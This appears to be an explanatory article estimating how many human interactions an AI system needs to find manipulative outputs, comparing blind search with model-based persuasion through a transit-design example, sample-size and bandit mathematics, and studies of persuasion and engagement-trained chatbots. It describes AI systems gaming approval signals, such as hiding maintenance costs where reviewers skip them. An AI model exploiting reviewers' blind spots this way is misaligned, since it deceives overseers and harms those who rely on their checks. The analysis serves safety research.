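# How many human interactions an AI system needs to find ways to manipulate people

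## What does it mean to find a way to manipulate people by blind search?

An AI system manipulates a person when its output gets them to do, believe or approve something by exploiting a weakness in their judgement or their inability to check something. A system that scores well when people approve, click or buy can learn to do this even if its developers didn't plan it. It can find manipulative outputs by blind search, which means trying many outputs and keeping the ones that succeed, or by predicting how people will react. The two methods may differ greatly in how many times real people have to respond to outputs before the system finds a manipulative one. That number matters for safety because some researchers hope to protect people by building systems that know little about them or get little feedback from them.

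Suppose a city uses a program to design its mass transit network. This example adapts one from *Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) ask when people should trust a design that looks good to them. For each design, the program delivers a route map, a timetable, a passenger forecast, a cost table and some pages of argument. One engineer has an afternoon to review each design and answers only "approved" or "rejected". The program scores a point for every approval.

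In one version of the story, the program has no model of the engineers who review its designs. It makes random changes, such as moving a station, reordering the tables, printing the forecast to two decimal places, or putting the maintenance costs in an appendix. Most changes make no difference to whether a design is approved. Designs with the maintenance costs in an appendix pass a little more often, because tired engineers don't open it, so the program keeps that feature. After enough reviews, it regularly wins approval for networks that the city cannot afford to maintain.

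In the other version, the program has learned from a large body of writing, including audit reports, engineering textbooks and psychology. It predicts from this that a reviewer with one afternoon will check the construction costs and skip the appendices. It compares thousands of layouts against that prediction before anyone sees one, and the layout it submits passes on the first afternoon. The engineer reads the same document and makes the same mistake in both versions, which differ only in the number of afternoons needed.

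### The basic terms

The design with the buried maintenance costs is an *exploit*, an output that gets a person to do, believe or approve something by taking advantage of a weakness in their judgement or of something they cannot check. *Blind search*, or black-box search, means trying outputs and keeping those that score well, with no prior knowledge of why people respond as they do. A *human model* is any component or learned knowledge that predicts how people will respond, whether engineers built it or the system learned it from data. *Model-based persuasion* means using a human model to predict how people will respond to outputs before anyone sees them, and choosing outputs based on those predictions.

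Each afternoon of review is one *interaction*, an occasion when a real person sees an output and responds. The *outcome signal* is the part of that response that reaches the system or its developers and affects later outputs. In this example, the signal is one word, even if the engineer also frowned at the cost table, called a colleague and nearly said no.

A rule that predicts what people do counts as a human model, even if it contains nothing about beliefs or feelings. A very crude example is "designs with the maintenance costs at the back pass more often", which predicts what engineers do. Blind search therefore does not stay entirely blind, because the random program's record of approvals gives it a rule like this, which it could use in the next city.

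### Manipulation without intent

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sorted existing definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about machine minds. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that exposes manipulation by chatbots, characterizes AI manipulation by covert steering and an objective hidden from the user.

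The definition of an exploit leaves out intent because the city's loss is the same whether or not a program intends it. The random transit program does no planning about the engineer, so if the definition required intent, blind search could never count as manipulation, however many unaffordable networks it got past review.

Leaving intent out of the definition has a drawback, which Carroll and colleagues describe. A system exploring at random may do something covert and harmful once, by accident, and calling that manipulation seems too lax. Blind search also keeps what works, which answers much of that worry. When the program keeps a layout because it passes, and submits it again next month, the behavior has become a systematic pattern even though nobody deliberated. Intent is also hard to use in practice, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it in a machine.

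*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) similarly explains that the Act's ban on harmful manipulation also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them or because manipulation is a way to game human feedback. "Merely incidental" manipulative behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

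The ban also requires actual or likely significant harm, whereas an exploit need not be harmful. For example, when a country makes organ donation the default on a form, registrations rise because people seldom change defaults. Carroll and colleagues cite this as a manipulation that many would consider beneficial, but it still works on a weakness. An exploit can also consist of true statements, such as telling a friend about recent plane crashes to stop them from flying. But an exploit must succeed. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds or behaviour, so counting the guilt trips and false deadlines in a transcript does not show how many exploits it contains.

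### A scale from blind search to human modelling

Few real systems are wholly blind, and none has a complete model of people. A system's place between these extremes depends on its *prior*, meaning what it knows about people before its first outcome signal. The prior determines which outputs the system tries first.

A random text generator is an extreme case of blind search. A program that picks letters and spaces at random has a one in 27²⁰ (about 4 × 10²⁸) chance of writing the twenty characters "only two places left" on any given attempt. Many other phrases would also pressure a buyer, so the chance of producing some manipulative phrase is higher but still tiny. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that a randomly initialised AI system could behave in a maximally manipulative way, but with extremely low probability.

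An advertising test is considerably further from pure blind search. The advertiser writes several versions of an advertisement, shows each to a share of the visitors and keeps the one that draws the most clicks. Picking the winner by counting clicks requires no knowledge of customers, but the versions came from a copywriter who knows something about them and never considered random letters. Much of the test's speed comes from this choice of candidates, made before any visitor clicks.

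A chatbot trained on ratings starts with a far richer prior than the copywriter's short list. It begins as a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and Carroll and colleagues point out that novels and internet text contain plenty of manipulation for a model to imitate. People then score its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, which resembles an advertising test on a larger scale. The ratings may reward an authoritative tone in answers that are wrong. Developers commonly use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score a new answer and is therefore a human model built on purpose.

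A language model asked to persuade lies closest to the modelling end, and it may have received no outcome signals about persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, worked with several universities to measure how persuasive 19 models were on more than 700 political issues. The study had over 76,000 participants, or roughly six for each pairing of a model with an issue. That is too few to find good arguments on each issue by trial and error, so the models must have drawn most of what they argued from what they already knew.

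No system is at the far end of the scale. A system there would have a complete human model, which would predict how any given person would react to any output, so it could do all its searching without interacting with anyone.

### Where the question comes from

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, compares the two routes. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and see which ones work, or can build a good predictive model of Bob and use it to search for actions that will persuade him. Christiano considers both techniques powerful for any goal that is easy to measure over a short time, but neither works for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Either kind of search can end in exploits because it is easy to observe Bob's vote but hard to tell whether his reasons are sound.

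He did not say which route is harder. Kumar and Garrabrant came closer to answering that. They argued that a good psychological model of humans would make it "much easier" for an advanced AI system to act against people's wishes, such as by hacking into secure systems, hiding its activity or manipulating people outright. The system could use the model to infer what mistakes people might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond to different behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant also argued that a system that models humans is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them, so a bug is more dangerous in a system that models people. They also worried that a human model makes it harder for people to audit the system's work. They called for more research on AI systems without human models, but granted that their arguments were not decisive.

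*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a related proposal to stop an AI from modelling minds in more detail than a permitted class of models allows, partly so that it could not manipulate its programmers. The AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. A commenter on the entry doubts that anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness for safety, and finds it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people.

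Kumar and Garrabrant don't quantify "much easier." A system without a psychological model would probably need many trials on people to discover what a system with one could work out, if exploits are rare among the outputs it tries and if it starts out ignorant of people and learns little as it goes. Exploits may not be rare. If engineers skip every appendix, a large share of random layouts will hide something from them, and a blind program will soon find one. Kumar and Garrabrant also question how complete the system's ignorance can be. A transit network is for people to use, so the task of designing one is hard even to specify without some model of them, and abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them. They thought an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world was much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video, as today's language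 models are.

### People, trials and signals

A statement such as "the system needed 600 interactions" doesn't specify how many people took part, how many trials each person completed, or how much information the system got from each outcome signal.

Six hundred afternoons of review could mean one engineer reading 600 designs or 600 engineers reading one each. With one engineer, the program learns his blind spots, but he may notice the maintenance costs drifting towards the back. If the reviews are spread across 600 engineers, the program learns what engineers in general overlook, and none of them sees enough to grow suspicious. The *interaction volume*, the total number of interactions before the program has found and confirmed an exploit, could be the same in both cases.

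The information in a signal has a standard measure, the bit. If engineers approve a fraction *p* of the designs, each verdict carries on average at most

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. When they approve half the designs this is exactly one bit. When they approve 95 per cent it falls to about 0.29, because the program could have guessed most verdicts, and 600 afternoons then yield at most about 172 bits instead of 600. A rating in whole points from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits (log₂ 101), though much of that will be noise, since few people can say why they chose 63 over 61. A written remark such as "I had trouble finding the maintenance costs" can be worth more than a long run of verdicts, but only to a system that understands English. The random program can do nothing with it. So a richer prior improves the system's first attempts and also lets it learn more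 from each reply.

Akbulut and colleagues report enough detail to tell the three quantities apart. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some talked to the model, Gemini 3 Pro, for at least five turns each, while a control group read information cards. Before and after, everyone rated their belief about a topic in public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. They then faced two tasks that tested whether they would act on that belief, one of them with money. The model's designers had given it a great deal of knowledge about people through its training text. During a conversation, only what the participant typed could change what the model wrote next, because the final rating came after the conversation ended.

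The researchers therefore needed the 10,101 people to detect average effects across three topics and three countries. The sample size does not show that the model needed nearly that many people to find an output that worked. Large persuasion experiments are easy to misread this way because the headline number is nearly always the number of participants.

Two claims about how many human interactions a system needs to find exploits remain untested. The first is that blind search needs too many to matter in practice. People are slow and costly to consult, and they may notice that a program keeps probing them, so if exploits are rare, a system without a human model will run out of willing reviewers long before it finds one. Keeping human models out of AI systems would then be a real protection. The second claim is that a few outcome signals suffice. A system that already predicts people well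 starts with a short list of outputs that will probably work and needs real reactions only to choose among them, so cutting its feedback from a million ratings to a few hundred would change very little. Both claims could be true, each of a different kind of system. Which one applies depends on how much the system knew about people at the start and how common exploits are among the outputs it would try first.

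## How many trials does blind search need in theory?

The number of trials a blind search needs depends mainly on two quantities. The *exploit share*, α, is the fraction of the outputs a system would try that are exploits. The *gap*, Δ, is the difference in success rate between an exploit and an ordinary output. The system needs more trials to come across an exploit when α is small, and more to tell it apart from ordinary outputs when Δ is small.

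### Telling an exploit from an ordinary output

Suppose the transit program has two layouts. Engineers approve the ordinary one 5 per cent of the time and the one with the maintenance costs in an appendix 6 per cent of the time. The program can learn little from one review of each, since engineers will probably reject both, so it has to compare approval rates over many reviews. The random error in a rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of reviews, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many. The number of reviews needed therefore grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two approval rates.

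Medical researchers use the same reasoning to decide how many patients a trial needs. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the formula for comparing two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*n* is the number of people who see each output. *z*₁ depends on how often the test may report a difference that isn't there, and *z*₂ on how often it must detect one that is. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) lists the conventional values as 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate and 0.842 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power). With these values, the first factor is about 7.85.

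For a rise from 5 to 6 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,150 people for each layout. If the exploit instead raised approval from 5 to 50 per cent, the result would be 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.25) / 0.2025, or about 12. This second figure is rough, because Gan warns that the formula needs at least five expected successes and five expected failures in each group, and 12 people at 5 per cent give only 0.6 expected successes. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, needs about 17 people per layout. By either method, a few dozen reviews can expose a strong exploit, compared with thousands for a weak one.

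### Finding a rare exploit

The program doesn't start with an exploit in hand. If one in every 1,000 layouts it generates is an exploit, it will have to generate 1,000 on average before it meets one, and it cannot recognise that one without testing it. Each candidate needs enough reviewers to reveal a gap of Δ, so the total grows roughly as

1/α × 1/Δ² = 1/(αΔ²).

For the strong exploit this comes to 1,000 × 12 = 12,000 interactions, and for the weak one to about 8 million. (These totals count only the people who see candidates, since one group that sees ordinary layouts can serve as the comparison for all of them.)

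If the program has learned from audit reports what reviewers tend to miss, and one in ten of its layouts is an exploit, it needs about 120 interactions to find the strong exploit and about 80,000 to find the weak one. The prior reduces both numbers by the same factor of 100, but it doesn't make a weak exploit easier to confirm once the program has generated it.

The text a language model learned from may largely determine α before anyone rates an answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that this mainly raises the probability of successful behaviour the model could already produce. Models trained this way do better than their versions from before reinforcement learning when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but the earlier versions often catch up when both get many. This evidence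 comes from reasoning problems, so it applies to persuasion only by analogy.

### False alarms and early stopping

A search through many candidates also produces false winners. With a 5 per cent two-sided test, about 2.5 per cent of ordinary layouts will look significantly better than the baseline by luck. If 1,000 candidates include one exploit, about 25 ordinary layouts will pass, and the test will miss the exploit one time in five. As a result, only about 3 per cent of the layouts that pass will be exploits. The informed program, with ten candidates, will produce about 0.2 false winners on average, and nearly 80 per cent of its layouts that pass will be exploits.

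The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent error rate among the candidates. With 1,000 candidates, *z*₁ rises from 1.96 to 4.06, and detecting the strong exploit takes 35 people per candidate instead of 12. With ten candidates, it takes 20 people per candidate. The blind program therefore needs 35,000 people and the informed one needs 200, so the prior now reduces the number of people needed by a factor of about 180.

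Giving every candidate the same number of reviewers is wasteful, however, because the program could drop most ordinary layouts after a rejection or two. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, found the best way to do this for coins. Their searcher has an endless supply of coins, of which a share α are "heavy" and land heads more often than the rest. For each coin it keeps a likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and measures how much better "heavy" explains the tosses so far than "not heavy". It always tosses the coin with the highest ratio, and it stops when some coin's ratio reaches

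(1 − α)(1 − δ) / (αδ),

where δ is the chance of error it will accept. Chandrasekaran and Karp proved that no other strategy reaches this level of confidence with fewer tosses on average.

For the strong exploit, an approval multiplies a layout's ratio by 0.50/0.05 = 10, and a rejection multiplies it by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. A single rejection takes a new layout below 1, so the program drops it and tries another. With δ at 5 per cent, the blind program has to reach a ratio of about 19,000, which takes five approvals in a row, and the informed program has to reach 171, which takes three. Under this rule, the blind program needs about 2,700 reviews on average and the informed one about 30. The rule discards half of all exploits at their first review but still saves reviews overall, because generating a new candidate uses no reviews.

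| Search | Blind (α = 1/1,000) | Informed (α = 1/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong exploit (5% to 50%), simple count | 12,000 | 120 |
| Strong exploit, corrected for false alarms | 35,000 | 200 |
| Strong exploit, best adaptive rule | 2,700 | 30 |
| Weak exploit (5% to 6%), simple count | 8 million | 80,000 |
| Weak exploit, corrected for false alarms | 25 million | 140,000 |

The adaptive rule must be given α and both success rates in advance, which a blind search wouldn't have. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) gives an algorithm that doesn't need them. It guesses how rare and how heavy the heavy coins are, searches as if the guess were right, and doubles its limit on tosses whenever a round of guesses finds nothing. It needs more tosses than an algorithm given the true values, but only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/(αΔ²). Not having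 those values adds many more tosses when a search tosses every coin the same small number of times. If that number is too low for the gap between the success rates, so many ordinary coins do well by chance that the heavy ones are hard to pick out, and the number of tosses needed can grow as 1/α² instead of 1/α.

Jamieson and colleagues also restate a lower bound that applies to every procedure, however it chooses the next toss. Unless the success rates are close to 0 or 1, the expected number of tosses is at least a constant times 1/(αΔ²). So a blind searcher loses little by not knowing how common or how strong exploits are, and is held back mainly by not knowing which outputs to try.

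An advertiser who tests a fixed set of versions faces a closely related problem called best-arm identification. *Open Problem* (2016) states a lower bound that Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved for it. The bound is the sum of 1/Δ² over every version except the best, multiplied by log(1/δ), where Δ is how far each version falls short of the best. If one of 1,000 versions is an exploit and the others are equally ordinary, the sum is 999/Δ², which is again about 1/(αΔ²). *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) gives a tighter bound and a strategy that attains it as δ approaches zero. The strategy estimates what share of the trials each version should get.

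When the program is comparing only two outputs, early stopping saves less. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) puts the typical saving at about half the sample, and *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) shows that the average saving rises with the power of the test, up to a limit of 75 per cent. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) compared sequential and fixed tests on more than 40,000 experiments from a commercial platform for comparing versions of web pages and similar products. The sequential test sometimes ran two to three times longer than a fixed test designed with perfect knowledge of the gap, but it was usually much shorter when the designer had misjudged the gap by 30 or 50 per cent.

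### When outputs share features

The lower bound of 1/(αΔ²) assumes that testing one candidate reveals nothing about the others. This is true of coins but not of layouts that share features. Suppose there are twenty features that a layout can have or lack, such as an appendix for the maintenance costs or a forecast to two decimal places, which makes about a million possible layouts. If each feature shifts the approval rate by a fixed amount, the program can choose each layout's features at random and use the same verdicts to measure all twenty effects, comparing approval rates with and without each feature. About 16,300 reviews, about half of them with any given feature, would be enough to measure a one-point effect for each, and most of the million layouts would never have to be tested.

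Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a result of this kind for a simplified language model in which a fixed list of features determines how the model can change. Their equivalent of 1/α is coverage, which is roughly the number of answers someone must draw from the pre-trained model before a highly rated one turns up by chance. A common training method, which only collects ratings on whatever the current model writes, can need about that many ratings. A method that deliberately seeks out informative answers needs a number of ratings that grows with the square of the number of features, regardless of coverage.

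The computer's work does not shrink in the same way. Foster and colleagues show that any algorithm in their framework must still draw about as many answers from the model as the coverage figure, up to a limit set by how far training may move the model. But people don't have to read most of those answers, so if exploits are rare but share features with other outputs, much of the search work can move from people to computers.

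This weakens the case for relying on 1/α as a safety margin, but it also makes the search less blind. Someone has to supply the list of features, and they would be unlikely to include "maintenance costs in an appendix" unless they suspected that reviewers skip appendices.

### Exploits that take several steps

Some exploits work only as a sequence, as when a salesman builds up trust before he names a price. Suppose a program makes ten moves, each chosen from five options, as in some ten-round trust games, and exactly one sequence succeeds. There are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible sequences. If the person reacts only at the end, and a nearly correct sequence does no better than a completely wrong one, the program has to guess. Even if the person always reacted the same way to the same sequence, the program would have to try about half of them on average, or 4.9 million.

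If the person reacts to every move, the program can settle the moves one at a time, which takes at most five trials for each of ten moves, or 50 in all. If the reactions are noisy but there is a strong effect at each move, testing all 50 options on 12 people each would take about 600 interactions.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the hard version a combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which a good action moves the learner one step along a chain, a bad action ends the attempt, and the reward comes only at the end of the chain. A learner that chooses randomly between two actions at each of *H* steps needs on the order of 2^*H* attempts to reach the reward.

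A learner can often avoid needing this many attempts, even without any extra reward. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner can solve the classic combination lock in a number of attempts polynomial in *H* if it can recognise positions it has already reached. When it returns to a familiar position, it tries an action it hasn't tried there. The paper then builds harder locks in which the same underlying position can look different on every visit, so the learner cannot easily tell where it is.

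A conversation resembles these harder locks. A person's replies are evidence of whether that person is becoming more trusting or more suspicious, but two people in the same frame of mind will rarely type the same words. A program with no knowledge of language would treat each reply as new. A language model could treat "fine, I suppose" and "ok, go on then" as probably marking the same stage of the conversation. A human model may therefore save the most trials in long interactions.

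*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calculates how much extra rewards reduce the number of steps needed by a learner moving along a chain of positions. With ten positions on either side of the start and a reward only at one end, the learner needs at least 1,023 steps on average. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar positions cuts this to 220. Adding well-designed rewards along the way cuts it to at most 22.

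Scoring only the end does not always require so many trials, though. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step task in which a learner rewarded at each step needs a number of trials that grows with the square of the number of features, while one rewarded only at the end needs exponentially many. But it also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from final rewards alone when one fixed spread of situations and actions covers reasonably well what every candidate strategy would do. The number of trials then grows only with the cube of the number of steps. Comparing two complete attempts works about as well as scoring them. The figure of 9.8 million is thus a worst case, in which the sequences have nothing in common that the program could learn from.

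### The information in each response

Information theory sets a lower limit on how many trials any search needs. Picking one of *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits. Since a yes/no verdict carries at most one bit, a program needs at least ten verdicts to pick one layout out of 1,000, and at least 24 to pick one sequence out of 9.8 million.

These limits are far below the numbers of trials worked out above because most verdicts carry much less than a whole bit. An engineer's verdict would carry a whole bit if it could reveal whether the exploit is among the first 500 layouts, but the transit program can only show him one layout at a time. That layout is almost certainly ordinary, and he will almost certainly reject it. When α is 1/1,000 and the exploit is strong, the first verdict carries about 0.0012 bits about whether that layout is the exploit. When α is 1/10, it carries about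 0.095 bits, or 80 times as much. A good prior therefore reduces the information needed from ten bits to 3.3 and also makes each response far more informative.

People's inattention reduces the information further. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time people took to answer carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. A system that records hesitation as well as clicks can therefore learn things that clicks alone would hardly show.

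In Xing's model, the number of answers needed to learn which of two outputs people would prefer on reflection grows as 1/(β²δ²), where β measures how closely people attend to the difference between the outputs and δ now stands for the size of that difference. If people attend a tenth as closely, the learner needs 100 times as many answers. Xing also proves a limit that holds even when the learner chooses each question based on all the earlier answers. The limit depends on the total information in the answers, so choosing better questions helps only if people's answers then contain more information.

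This penalty mainly affects someone trying to learn what people would approve after careful thought, since a search for exploits only requires learning what they do approve. Because the engineers don't open the appendix, the city can't easily learn from their verdicts which networks it can afford, but the program can still learn that those layouts pass more often.

A small amount of information can also be worth far more than its size suggests. *Measuring Optimization Power* measures how strongly a process steers towards a result by taking the probability that a random choice would do as well, then calculating the base-two logarithm of one over that probability. Hitting a one-in-1,000 target counts as about ten bits. The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked whether observing n extra bits about the world can add at most n bits of optimization. He measured optimization slightly differently,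 by how much someone could learn about a system's goal from the outcome it brings about.

Wentworth concluded that the answer is no. In his counterexample, a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. A sender who has to guess the password gets through once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so each attempt sends about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who knows the password can send the full million bits, so 50 bits of knowledge add almost a million. Wentworth then guessed that one observed bit can at most roughly double the bits of optimization, apart from a small extra amount.

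Some problems instead require more information for each improvement. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) describes a simple choice problem in which each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information, or about 2.9 bits. Influencing people probably involves both kinds of problem. The short fact that reviewers with one afternoon skip the appendices would, like a password, help a program with every design it submits. Adjusting an argument to one reader's opinions on a dozen subjects probably takes a little more information for each small gain.

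The password example is about how useful knowledge is once a system has it. Finding that knowledge by blind search can still be hopeless. A system that learns only whether its whole guess at a 50-bit password was right needs about 2⁴⁹ guesses on average. If it could test one bit at a time, 50 guesses would be enough. If it had already read the password in a book, it wouldn't need to guess at all.

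### The unknown values of α and Δ

The worked examples range from about 30 interactions to 25 million, and the mathematics doesn't determine where a real system falls in that range. Researchers can estimate Δ by showing people different messages and comparing the results. Estimating α is harder, because α depends on the system's prior, the task and the people, and because someone must decide which of the system's outputs count as exploits.

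The coin model also allows only two kinds of output, whereas real exploits vary in strength. A blind search will tend to find the kind with the largest αΔ² first, which need not be the strongest. Suppose one layout in 1,000 raises approval from 5 to 50 per cent, while one in ten raises it from 5 to 10 per cent. By the simple count, finding the strong exploit takes 12,000 interactions. The weaker one needs about 430 people per candidate but only ten candidates, so the program would find it after about 4,300 interactions. Estimating how long people are safe from blind search therefore requires the frequency of both mild and severe exploits.

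## How many human reactions have working systems used?

Political campaigns have produced some of the best measurements of how much messages differ in their effects. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses tests that 51 American campaigns commissioned in 2018 and 2020 from Swayable, a company that tests ads online. The data cover 146 experiments on 617 video ads, with about 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service video, then typically rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Every ad favoured a Democrat or attacked a Republican. Swayable provided every test that met the researchers' criteria, so no campaign could keep its failures out of the analysis.

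The average ad raised support for its candidate by 2.3 points out of 100 in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. After allowing for random error, Hewitt and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was 1.4 points in 2018 (*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the article's 1.5), 0.5 points in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.3 points in the presidential race. The 0.5-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be zero. Averaged over the three groups, an ad one standard deviation above the mean was about 50% more effective than the average ad.

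The people who made these ads already knew a good deal about voters. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of the 2018 ads and 99 per cent of the 2020 ads moved people in the intended direction, so a campaign that picked an ad without testing it would rarely pick a useless one. Not all of these ads were manipulative, since an ad can win votes with a true and relevant fact. The archive's results cover every kind of persuasion, and nobody has separated the manipulation from the rest.

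Testing could only help a campaign choose among ads that mostly worked, and the gaps between them were small. If voters are evenly split and answer yes or no, detecting a gap of 1.4 points takes about 20,000 people per ad, and detecting half a point takes about 157,000, based on the sample-size formula for comparing two success rates. The campaigns showed each ad to between 348 and 717 people on average. Using a ten-point scale and asking background questions about party makes the answers less noisy, but tests of this size still could not show reliably which of two similar ads was better.

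A campaign can benefit from testing ads even if it can't be certain the test picked the best one, because the winner of a noisy test is still better than average more often than not. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that spent $200 for each vote it gained by airing an untested ad. Testing ads first gained it 1,581 extra votes on a media budget of $1 million and 15,197 on a budget of $5 million, or about 32 and 61 per cent more than without testing. The best plan spent 10 to 13 per cent of the budget on making and testing extra ads. With a $5 million budget, that would pay for at most 260,000 respondents at the assumed price of $2.50 each. Making a new ad cost $15,000, as much as 6,000 respondents.

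The simulation assumes that every ad loses the same proportion of its effect between a survey and a real election. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this. They estimate that effects in the field are about a hundred times smaller, so a campaign testing ads on actual votes would need about 10,000 times as many people as one using survey answers.

To check whether anyone could have picked the better ads without a test, research assistants also coded each ad for features that scholars or campaign staff believe matter, such as its tone, its messenger and the emotion it appeals to. Only one of 39 checks found that a feature worked the same way in different elections. Pushier ads did more to make people like the candidate in both groups of 2020 races, but not to win their votes. General rules about how people are persuaded were a poor guide for choosing among professional ads, which helps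 to explain why campaigns keep paying for tests. According to Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, the company ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

### Training on what users do

A company with a popular chatbot can train on reactions that its users produce anyway, whereas a campaign tests a handful of finished ads. Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used these conversations to make its chatbot more engaging. The researchers started from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature. They then trained a small reward model to predict whether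 a user would keep talking after a given reply. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

Irvine and colleagues provide the most informative of these cases about volume because they varied the amount of feedback. They trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million chatbot replies, each paired with what the user did next. Their fitted line shows that 62,000 replies made conversations about 4 per cent longer than with a chatbot that had no reward model, and each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points. With all 24 million, conversations were about 50 per cent longer, although 14 points of that came from showing the reward model more of each conversation. A system that already writes fluent English can therefore gain something from tens of thousands of reactions, but it needs many times more for large gains.

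Some gains cost no further reactions at all. When the chatbot wrote 16 replies for the reward model to choose from instead of four, conversations lengthened by about another 14 per cent. (The paper prints an X where the margin of error should be.)

The choice of signal mattered as well as its volume. In a thirty-day test, a reward model that predicted whether people would continue talking raised the share of new users who stayed with the app by 12 per cent. One that predicted whether they would ask for a different reply raised it by 25 per cent, and one that combined the two raised it by 30 per cent. Star ratings were less useful. Users gave 84 per cent of rated replies the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while one trained to predict ratings of at least two stars lengthened conversations by about 9 per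 cent. This was despite the four-star signal carrying more information, about 0.63 bits per rated reply compared with about 0.12. A signal's information content measures how much a system could learn from it, but not whether learning it would help the system achieve its goal.

Irvine and colleagues treated longer conversations as better ones. In the main text of their paper, they report no test of whether users were better off. Later experiments addressed that question with simulated vulnerable users.

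Clicks on advertisements are a sparser signal, since only about three views in a hundred produce one. Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used old ads that people had written to train the tool's language model to write text that draws more clicks. Advertisers had often run several texts with the same picture and audience, which gave the researchers seven million pairs in which one text had a higher click rate than the other. They accepted only texts with at least 2,000 views, so their companion set of 5.5 million texts represents at least 11 billion views.

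Many of the seven million pairs must have been labelled wrongly. Telling a click rate of 3.1 per cent from one of 3.3 per cent takes about 120,000 views of each text, so a pair near the 2,000-view minimum gives little evidence of which text is better. The reward model that Jiang and colleagues trained on these pairs picked the better of two unfamiliar texts only 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. It still improved the writing. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those given the writing model trained with it had a click rate of about 3.3 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for those whose model had only imitated good ads. Training too long made the text repetitive or irrelevant even as the reward model's scores kept rising, so the researchers used an earlier version. They also penalised length, because the model tended to write longer and longer ads.

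Meta already had the clicks from years of ordinary advertising, so none of the people behind those 11 billion views was reacting to the model's own writing. A company in that position can collect a very large number of interactions before its search begins, at no extra cost.

Love reactions are rarer still. Users of Meta's AI assistant can press on a reply and choose a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict these hearts from a million examples, 100,000 of which had received one. Collecting that many hearts at that rate takes about 100 million replies. Each reply provides at most 0.011 bits of information about what earns a heart, less than a fiftieth of what a four-star verdict on Chai's app can provide.

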